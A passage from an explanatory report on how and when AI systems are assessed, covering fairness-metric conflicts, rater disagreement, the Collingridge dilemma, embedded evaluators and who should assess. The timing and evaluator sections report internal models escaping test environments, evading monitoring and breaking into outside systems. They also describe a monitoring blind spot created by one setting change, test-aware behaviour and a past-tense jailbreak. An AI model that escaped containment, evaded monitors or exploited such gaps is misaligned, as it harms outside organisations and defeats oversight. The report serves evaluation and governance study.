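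In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova put the base rates at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Under the formula, if white defendants had the black defendants' base rate but kept their own *PPV* and *FNR*, their false positive rate would rise from 23% to about 38%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates, and the differences in *PPV* and *FNR* account for the rest.

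A designer could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose the tool flags 20% of non-reoffenders and misses 40% of reoffenders in both of the invented groups. It then flags 400 people in group A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 320 in group B, of whom 180 reoffend. A flagged person now has a 75% chance of reoffending in group A and a 56% chance in group B. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that Chouldechova did something similar with the real scores, changing how they were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of correct high-risk predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, which widened the gap on Northpointe's measure.

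Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They wanted a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, a property called *calibration*. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders likewise. A score can meet all these conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Chouldechova's formula allows a further exception, a tool that misses some reoffenders but never flags anyone wrongly, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates. But a larger share of the people it calls low-risk will reoffend in the group with the higher base rate, so it still fails Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions.

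They did not take a side on which condition to give up, and there is a serious argument for keeping each one. If a score is not calibrated within each group, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. If people who do not reoffend get higher scores on average in one group than in another, they are worse off although they have done nothing to deserve it.

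### Choosing a measure

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if an assessor tolerates a small difference on each measure. They worked out whether a suitable model could exist for given base rates and tolerances, then looked for such models in five real datasets. They found many models that came close to equality on *PPV*, *FNR* and *FPR* together, even when the base rates differed moderately. Coming close was often easier with few places to fill, such as a handful of job interviews.

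If the *PPV* for the invented groups rises from 60% to 90% and everything else stays the same, the false positive rates fall to about 6.7% for group A and 2.9% for group B. The difference shrinks from 23 percentage points to 4, which an assessor with a 5-point tolerance would accept. A better predictor can therefore make the conflict much smaller, so evidence about how well a tool predicts is relevant to the dispute. But group A's rate is still 2.3 times group B's, and an assessor who compares ratios would see no improvement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the seemingly innocuous choice between a difference and a ratio can decide whether possible discrimination goes undetected.

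Altering the data until the base rates match is less promising. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data this way. The usual measures then suggested parity, but there was still a disparity of about 10% in data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

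Adding measures to the list does not end the disagreement either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, note that researchers on educational and employment tests were already proposing incompatible definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. They prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the data for two groups differ in any way, the model could satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate one that isn't on it. This result depends on a very demanding definition of fairness, under which the groups' data must not differ in any respect. Most people would not call a hiring tool unfair just because its male and female applicants live at different average distances from the office. Smola and Smola also show that the worst remaining difference shrinks as a designer adds well-chosen criteria, so a longer checklist can still be better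 evidence than a short one.

An assessment tool that returns a verdict on fairness therefore has to choose a measure or report the conflict. The US four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.8 threshold for hiring tools, uses only selection rates. But *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* argues that reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. In the experiments in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), the verdict on the same model and data varied with the decision threshold and how the researchers defined the groups, as well as with the measure.

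One sensible way to choose is to consider what happens to the people the tool gets wrong. Chouldechova considers a rule under which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. If the label adds 12 months, non-reoffenders serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and about 2.1 in group B, so the false positive rate seems hard to ignore. If the label brings a place in a support programme instead, a false positive does the person little harm, and Bell and colleagues suggest looking at who misses out on help. In the hiring case, the qualified applicant whom the tool rejects has the strongest complaint.

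People may not want a single measure. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports that most stakeholders who assessed the fairness of an AI system chose different metrics for different features, such as age or sex. A designer who uses one metric for every feature may save effort but would overrule most of those participants.

The mathematical proofs did not settle what the courts should do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. After the proofs appeared, Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had made no changes.

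### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The parties to the COMPAS dispute used different measures, but experts can also disagree when they apply the same scale to the same text. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes, practised on examples and discussed their differences. They then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

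The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and anything below 0.40 is poor under the guidelines the researchers used. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.087, for whether the AI kept within proper boundaries, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores makes them more reliable, but even then no factor reached 0.60, the threshold for "good".

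Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, a rating differed from the mean of the three by 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. One other category, the reinforcement of hallucinations, was slightly higher at 0.602, but the six individual responses that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm. This is a problem for using expert ratings as a safety test, because the ratings are least dependable where a mistake could be fatal.

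Interviews afterwards suggested that the experts were applying different standards. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to any response that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made someone close the chat. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances, which the AI can't see, and was the strictest overall. The experts differed most on boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A gave a 4.

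If one psychiatrist gives a score of 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, which neither believes is right. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree on principle, so better calibration could not resolve the disagreement. They would rather keep the disagreement visible than average the scores.

The study supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. A and C applied different standards, and each could explain why. But with only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that person's habits. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how consistent their own ratings would be over time. They saw replies to single messages, without the history a clinician would normally have. The correlation coefficient also falls when the responses are much alike, because there is less real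 difference to detect. On the severity of harm, the three psychiatrists' average scores were all between 3.9 and 4.7.

The wording of the scales may also have caused some of the disagreement. On the boundaries scale, a 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 meant "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither description. An assessor who looks for the disclaimer will lean towards 2, while one who looks for the referral will lean towards 4. The interpretation of the harm scores is also doubtful. The rubric awards a 5 for "no foreseeable harm", so if Expert C followed it, C's high scores mean that C saw the least danger, yet the analysis takes them as a sign that C saw the most.

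A designer could split the item on boundaries into two questions, one asking whether the response states that it comes from an AI and the other whether it diagnoses or prescribes. The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers, since anyone can check whether a sentence is there. They might still disagree about whether a response without the AI statement should fail, but the form would then record that disagreement separately from the score. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric is new and that further calibration might address some of the differences. A study could test how much by recruiting several psychiatrists of each outlook and giving half of them the old scale and half the new one.

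Part of the remaining dispute is also factual. Expert B's view depends on a prediction that people who get a cold reply won't try again. Expert A worried that a reassuring reply might delay treatment for years. Researchers could test both predictions by following users over time, but not by rating single replies. If cold replies drove many people away, Expert A might mark them down too. Whatever the results, both experts would still have to judge how many users it is acceptable to lose to prevent one dangerous reply.

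### When designers and lawmakers wait for each other

Someone with authority can end an argument about values, at least for practical purposes, by making a rule, but Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence*, found that rule-makers often have the same problem as assessors. They selected 50 papers in law, computer science, information systems and the social sciences from 2,103 search results, and identified seven obstacles to assessing AI. Two are ethical: deciding whether a system meets ethical standards, and foreseeing its effects on society. Two are legal: existing laws that fit AI badly, and trade secrecy that denies assessors access. The other three are that AI systems are hard to explain, that disclosure brings risks, and that systems keep changing after the assessment.

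These obstacles reinforce one another in what Brecker and colleagues call "vicious circles". Developers look to regulation to find out what they should build. Lawmakers hesitate to regulate because they don't know what the technology can do and ethicists have not agreed on a standard to write into law. Assessors need a requirement to check against, so they have to wait for both.

Explainability is a good example, because researchers use "interpretability", "transparency" and "comprehensibility" loosely for the same idea or for related ones. An assessor therefore can't be sure what a demand for an explainable system covers. Courts may eventually define explainability case by case. Meanwhile, engineers must choose among many explanation methods without knowing how much understanding the law will require, or whether it will allow lower accuracy in exchange. If they leave explanation out of the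 design, it is difficult to add during an assessment.

The obstacles are sometimes weaker than the literature suggests. Brecker and colleagues cite COMPAS as a system that trade secrecy shielded from public assessment. Secrecy stopped outsiders from examining how the formula produced a given score, but ProPublica could still count COMPAS's errors using only the scores and court records. Their review covers what scholars had written by January 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and it does not measure how often companies or parliaments put off decisions for these reasons.

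Lawmakers have since chosen some rules before the experts agreed, such as New York City's impact ratio for hiring tools and the EU's computing threshold for general-purpose models. Auditors can apply these rules even if many specialists would have preferred others. But developers may struggle to make older systems comply. Brecker and colleagues expect that developers who ignore ethical and legal issues during design will most likely be unable to adapt their systems to later rules.

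## When should an AI system be assessed?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and he thought they seldom do. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his summary that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and that later "control has become costly and slow".

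Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car's design would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that people also acquire an interest in keeping a technology going and resist controls on it.

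*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not consider it insurmountable. He gave up on early prediction and tried to make late correction easier. He called a decision *corrigible* if people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. He therefore favored low fixed costs, keeping several options open, and many small units over a few large ones. He also wanted monitoring to continue after a technology had become entrenched. An employer who took this advice would try the hiring tool in one department first, sign a short contract, keep some recruiters in practice at reading applications without a score, and check the results every few months.

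### Objections to the dilemma

Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, and Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to spend on it. The employer pays the extra recruiters even if the tool never fails. Whether they are worth their salaries depends on how often the tool will make mistakes and how serious those mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution either. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a faster but less flexible route may be better.

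Croy rejects the choice between knowing nothing and knowing too late, because the effects of a technology can be partly predicted. Forecasters in 1990 could predict far more about the effects of an electric car than forecasters in 1908 could about the car. When knowledge is scarce, Croy recommends that developers pursue several designs and make sure that some of them can be corrected. Croy's view seems right for the hiring tool. Employers knew about discrimination in hiring long before they bought AI, so an assessor can look for it before anyone uses the product.

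History also counts against the strictest form of the dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation involved harms with familiar physical causes, even when the technology was new. For example, a new engine still emits gases that chemists understand. Civil aviation's rare, complex failures are hard to analyse in advance, but it became very safe because engineers built in several layers of protection and a small number of competent organisations ran the system.

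But according to the same article, control has worked less well when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is broad and poorly defined, as with AI. The record is therefore more encouraging for AI harms such as unequal selection rates, a familiar problem with a known measure, than for harms such as a recruiter's slow loss of judgement, which depends on habits that form only with use.

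Other critics, whom Genus and Stirling discuss, object that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply. Engineers and users work out together what a product is for, so there are useful times to intervene after the first sketch and before the product is entrenched. Collingridge replied that an account of technology obviously includes its social side. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests escaping the dilemma either by keeping regulation flexible enough to follow new evidence or by trying to predict early which futures a technology might lead to. An assessor can do both by making a rough forecast at the start and checking it at each later stage.

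### From design to the latest update

| Moment | What an assessor can learn | What people can still change | Who usually has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The purpose, the people affected, foreseeable harms | Almost everything, including whether to build it | The developer and anyone it consults |
| Training | Which tendencies the training encourages | Data, rewards, whether to continue | The developer's researchers |
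| Use inside the developer | Behaviour with real tools and permissions | Permissions, monitoring, release plans | The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators |
| Before public release | Capabilities and failures under test | Filters, terms of use, the launch date | The developer and selected outsiders |
| After release | Actual use, misuse and effects | Settings, later versions, rules for use | Buyers, users and researchers, within the contract |
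| After an update | Whether earlier findings still hold | The update, if the developer can reverse it | The same people, if they know about the update |

These moments vary between parts of the same product. If the hiring vendor builds on a general-purpose model, it starts its own design after the model's release. The vendor can still choose what the score means and who sees it, but can't choose the model's training data.

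The natural time for an impact assessment is during design, when the developer can still decide to build something else. An organisation that buys a finished system has a similar opportunity just before first use, which is when the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is due. Before a system is in use, all the evidence is indirect and comes from older products or from people who might use the new one.

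During training, researchers can test intermediate versions of the model and inspect the tasks it learns from. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could expose tendencies that are hard to see in the finished model. For example, inspecting a sample of training tasks might reveal some that reward cheating. The tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. But training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, and outsiders seldom see them. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with tests that outsiders write and the developer runs.

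The next moment is when a company starts using a model internally, which is easy to overlook because the public may not have heard of the model yet. AI companies use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Charnock and colleagues argue that risk begins with this internal use. In July 2026, models inside OpenAI escaped from a restricted test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its internal models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, through test environments that staff had misconfigured. An assessment that starts when a company plans a public launch comes too late for such cases, and never happens for a model that the company intends only for itself.

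These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release. They are weaker evidence about routine internal work because they happened during tests, which at Anthropic were tests of the models' hacking skills. An assessor should therefore examine the test environment as well as the model. California has accepted part of the argument in its law SB 53, which requires the largest developers to summarize for the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

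Shortly before release, the developer has a nearly finished model and can still postpone the launch. Most outside evaluation has taken place at this point, usually without access to the developer's internal systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between these test results and what happens in the real world. One reason is that benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and some error-prone models scored about as well as more reliable ones. Another is that nobody can design tests for every future failure. For example, researchers got around models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

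Results also depend on the form of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own. The paper also warns that testing a model alone misrepresents how safe it will be as part of a larger system. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. Tests before release can still find faults worth fixing, but a model that passes them may have undetected faults.

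After an AI system is released, assessors can observe ordinary people using it for ordinary problems, and can see harms that arise only through long use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that fixed tests of a model's output before release cannot detect these harms even in principle. A developer could look for them before launch by running a long trial with volunteers, but would have to wait for the results. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, add that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may change their behaviour as users, goals and surroundings change. They want pilots and continued monitoring as well as benchmarks.

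*The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor accuracy, misuse and changes in performance in the AI systems they use, and that only 9% of small firms do. Problems are also harder to correct once a system is in use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it overnight, but customers may have reorganised their work around it. If the company has let people download the model, it can't recall the copies.

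Buyers can sign contracts that bar them from assessing an AI product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that almost licensed an AI product on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. Although the school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, it got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations.

An update can make all earlier evidence doubtful. A new version of a hiring system, for example, may be better on average but worse for one group of applicants, and the employer using it may not know about the change. Repeating every test would be expensive, but the employer could keep a set of old applications, run them through the system again after each update, and investigate any change in the scores. This check won't find new kinds of problems, and the employer would need to replace the applications now and then as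 jobs and applicants change.

### How timing limits the choice of method

Suppose an employer starts a twelve-month trial of version 1 of the hiring tool on the day it goes on sale, and the vendor releases a new version every four months. When the trial ends, the employer has good evidence about version 1, but version 4 has just come out. If the employer had installed each update as it arrived, the result would be an average over versions 1 to 3, all of them out of date. A benchmark could test version 4 overnight, but it would show how often the tool agrees with a panel of recruiters, not whether the employer makes better hires with it.

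Evaluators face a choice between strong evidence and timely results. O'Brien observes that *uplift studies*, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model, give strong evidence but are hard to complete before a release. Some reports from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also came too late because they took so long to produce.

Ho and colleagues classify the main methods by when people normally use them and what they can show:

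| Method | Usual stage | Can show cause and effect | Period covered | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before development | No | Medium | Broad |
| Benchmark | Before deployment | No | Short | Narrow |
| Red-teaming | Before deployment | No | Short | Medium |
| Pilot or randomised trial | During rollout | Yes | Medium | Broad |
| Audit | After deployment | No | Long | Broad |
| Quality assurance | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |
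| Performance measurement | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |

Pilots and trials can show cause and effect only if they have a control group. Colorado's labour department, for example, worked with Stanford University and the US Department of Labor to test a generative AI tool that helped staff gather facts for decisions on benefits. Reviewers liked the tool, and the results looked better than the historical record. But the comparison with the control group did not show the time savings that the researchers had expected. An agency that relied on user satisfaction and a before-and-after comparison could have bought the tool for a benefit it didn't provide. The trial also suggested that the tool might make reviewers' decisions more consistent, which the researchers would have missed if they had measured only speed.

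A trial can run continuously, through every update to the system. Ho and colleagues suggest combining quality assurance with random *hold-outs*, cases that staff handle without the AI. The employer could send a random 5% of applications each month to recruiters who can't see the score, then compare those hires with the rest. A small employer might need years to collect enough hires to draw any conclusion about one version, and by then the vendor would have replaced it. A large employer, or several employers that pooled their data, could get an answer sooner.

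### How long should evaluators stay?

At the companies that build the most advanced models, one response to constant change is *embedded assessment*. Independent evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues compare durations and schedules for it.

An assessment of fixed length is the easiest to plan. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That was enough time to find important faults. For example, changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring never covered it, which METR said would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. But a fixed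 deadline can stop evaluators from following an unexpected lead. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site and needed six. They still could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

With a flexible period, evaluators stay until they have completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. This suits a difficult investigation better, but costs are harder to predict and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. Continuous assessment avoids both the deadline and the gap before the next visit, but it needs the most staff and security. US regulators already assess some industries continuously, keeping at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a permanent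 presence at the largest banks.

If evaluators can't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. Visits at the developer's discretion are easy to arrange, but the developer may invite evaluators when it expects good results. Regular visits allow comparisons over time, although the developer can prepare for them. Visits after a defined event, such as an accident or a large increase in a model's capabilities, concentrate effort on times when something has changed. However, evaluators would depend on the developer to report the event, and after an accident the harm has already happened. Unannounced visits give a better picture of normal practice but are difficult to organise where visitors need vetting and special equipment.

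Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until that is feasible, they would accept regular visits of flexible length, with further visits after important events. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's head promised "ongoing access".

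The case for keeping evaluators at a company permanently is strongest where systems change weekly and a mistake could affect people outside the company. It is weaker for a stable product with few serious risks, where Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic reviews might work as well. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), critics also say that a long stay may make evaluators reluctant to criticise people they see every day.

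### The public-law case for continuing evaluation

Embedded assessment deals mainly with what happens inside the developer. Ho and colleagues are more concerned with the organisations that use AI, and they argue that US public law already gives federal agencies the authority and often the duty to keep evaluating it. They rely on three bodies of law:

- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. An agency that uses AI to process claims could include the tool's accuracy among its measures.
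- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to list the questions they need to answer about their programmes and to plan studies. An agency could treat an AI system with serious effects as a "significant" subject for a trial.
- Procurement law lets agencies test products before accepting them, set performance standards and require contractors to keep evidence that they meet those standards.

In 2025, the President's budget office issued memos that apply similar ideas directly to AI. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use and monitor them afterwards, and their contracts must allow both. A federal agency therefore probably could not have signed the law school's original contract.

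Ho and colleagues would match the effort spent on assessment to the risk. Every AI project would have performance measures that the agency reports each year. Contracts would add continuing quality checks, with the vendor doing much of the work, and the highest-stakes projects would also get pilots or randomised trials. They answer the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that vendors would have to compete on proven results instead of marketing, which could help useful products spread faster. The Colorado trial shows how a test can correct a buyer's expectations, but there is little evidence yet about the effect on innovation as a whole. Ho and colleagues also consider whether their approach suits AI agents, whose behaviour is harder to test, and argue that agents make it more important to check the whole process over time.

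The record of these laws is less encouraging, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Agencies can meet a duty to measure performance by choosing convenient measures. The US customs agency reported that a system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo had exceeded every target, but the targets covered measures such as uptime and the value of drugs seized, not accuracy or false positives. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days but took 218. It then set its 2025 target at 215. The agency emphasised automation in its plan but included almost nothing about how it would check the quality of the automated work.

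Many agencies have not used the Evidence Act for AI. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them. The budget office's memos are more specific about AI than the statutes, but a new administration can rescind the memos. Agencies are also short of money. The Treasury, with more than 100,000 employees, has fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation.

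## Who should assess AI systems?

Possible assessors of an AI system differ in *expertise*, the skill to run a test and interpret it, and in *access* to the system and to facts about it. They also differ in *independence*, whether they can report a bad result without harming themselves, and in *legitimacy*, whether the people affected accept their right to judge. The vendor of the hiring tool knows the model better than anyone else but may lose the sale if an assessment goes badly, while a rejected applicant, who gains nothing from the sale, has never seen the model. Other possible assessors fall somewhere between these two.

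| Assessor | Expertise | Access | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, the setting less well | Complete | Low, because it sells the product | Weak as a judge of its own work |
| Customer | Knows its own work, may lack technical staff | Whatever the contract allows | Fair before the purchase, lower afterwards | Can choose for itself, less clearly for the people it uses the system on |
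| Commercial auditor | Strong on records and controls, uneven on AI | Whatever the client agrees to | Depends on the next contract | Better with public accreditation |
| Non-profit evaluator | High for a few risks | By the developer's invitation | No product to sell, but needs donors and invitations | No public mandate |
| Academic | Broad, strong on method | Usually only the public product | Fairly high, unless a company funds the work | Peer review, but no public mandate |
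| Government institute | Varies with its budget | Sometimes early access and classified data | No product to sell, but exposed to politics | A public mandate, if the process is open |
| Affected people | Know what the system does to them | Their own cases | No stake in the sale, but a stake in the result | A strong claim to be heard |

These are typical cases with many exceptions. A large bank, for example, may employ better engineers than the start-up that sells it a product.

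Customers can test the product on their own work and refuse to buy it, which few outsiders can do. But their interests differ from those of the people they use it on. An employer soon notices when a hiring tool recommends someone who can't do the job, but it never meets the good applicants the tool rejected, so it has little reason to look for them.

Those applicants have the opposite problem, since each of them sees only one decision and can't tell from it whether the tool passes fewer women than men. Someone has to pool the cases, as ProPublica did with court records. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for letting any user, journalist or researcher report flaws. These people would include doctors, lawyers and people from countries where the developer has no staff. The speaker wants this in addition to developers' own testing,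 which outsiders can't replace.

### Four ways to develop a test

Before anyone can run a test, someone has to choose the risk, write the tasks and decide how to score the answers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compare four ways to organise this work:

- A government AI safety institute develops the test alone. It can use classified information and is independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and does little to build up a field of outside evaluators.
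- The institute develops the test together with experts it hires. This brings in specialised knowledge and keeps the work under public oversight, but the two sides have to coordinate.
- Outside groups develop the test with grants from governments, foundations or AI companies. They can experiment and replicate one another's work, but the public has less control over its quality.
- An AI company develops the test itself. It has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it has an interest in a test that its model will pass.

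The memo's method for choosing among them is to first find out who can develop a particular test, which depends on skills, money, security clearance and access to the model. The choice among those candidates then depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how serious the risk is. A conflict of interest matters less if a public body could easily detect a test that doesn't work.

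Testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified data and deep access to the model, so the memo by Thurnherr and colleagues assigns this work to a public institute. Researchers testing whether a model helps novices by explaining unclassified material need biologists and volunteers, but probably no secret information. For this kind of test, the memo would have governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

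Outside groups have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator that depends on contracts from AI companies may lose the next one if its report is harsh. The memo suggests that a public body could negotiate access on the evaluator's behalf, which would make the evaluator less dependent on the company. A city could do something similar for hiring tools by charging vendors a fee and choosing the auditors itself. The memo also recommends accreditation and public money for outside evaluators. One of its authors worked for Apollo Research, which could benefit from both.

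Assessment by public bodies also has drawbacks. A study of auditing in nine other settings, cited in the memo, found that public bodies tended to play a larger role where risks were high and information was sensitive, but that too much public involvement could make the system less efficient. A government may also have its own reasons to play down a bad result, for instance if it has promised that its country will lead in AI. Secrecy makes this hard to check. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced models.

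### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish about AI's effects on society. They collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 sources that appeared later, such as research papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported on their own models as well as other companies'. The study covers seven categories:

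| Category | What an evaluator looks for | Can outsiders evaluate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations in the model's output | Yes |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive material | Yes |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups of people | Yes |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | Mostly with the developer's figures |
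| Privacy | Leaks of personal data the model has memorised | Partly, without the training data |
| Financial cost | The cost of training and running the model | Mostly with the developer's figures |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data or screen content | Only with the developer's information |

The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0 to 3. A report that didn't mention an evaluation got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2. A 3 required enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial cost, the researchers adapted the scale to cover facts such as hardware and resource use.

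First-party reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations, and the gap appeared in all seven categories in a statistical model. But these averages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each category by name, so nearly every paper had something to report on its category, whereas a developer's release report gets a zero for each category it leaves out. Third-party papers apparently don't get zeros for omitted categories, because a paper about bias rarely measures carbon emissions, and counting such omissions as zeros would almost certainly pull the average below 2.64.

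The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers leave subjects out than that they describe their tests badly. The study's quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so the 0.77 probably includes evaluations that developers published later.

Reporting on the environment also declined in the same quarterly figures, from an average of about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. Reporting on bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, but that trend is less certain because it jumped to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study. New companies entering the market could explain some of the change, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely mentioned such tests for its most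 recent release.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Several interviewees said sensitive content got the most attention because it is easier to measure and because an offensive answer can damage a company's reputation.

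Interviewees also gave practical reasons. They said that most categories lacked meaningful evaluations and that new ones took a long time to design. One non-profit developer didn't have enough researchers. These explanations are plausible for privacy and labour, where reliable methods are scarce. They are less plausible for the environment, because developers had reported on it before and then stopped.

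The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was, so a developer could get a 3 by thoroughly describing a useless test. The ten interviewees, few of them from outside Europe and North America, can't represent the whole industry. Some of the study's authors disclosed that they had contributed to models or evaluations in the dataset, and they applied the same procedure to those as to the others.

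Outsiders could not fill the gaps even if they did all the assessment, because only developers know how many people labelled the data, what those people earned, or how much computing power the training took. Only 15 of the 186 release reports included any information about this labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it. Developers may also lack some facts, as one interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal a data centre's zip code, although the environmental impact depends on its location. Reuel and colleagues want laws that make developers disclose such facts, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and steady funding for outside evaluators.

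They also warn that evaluators who don't consult the people affected may end up testing their own assumptions. For example, a bias test that recognises only two genders will miss harm to non-binary people, however independent and skilled the evaluator is. Affected people may therefore be most useful when someone is deciding what a test should measure.

### The dispute over METR

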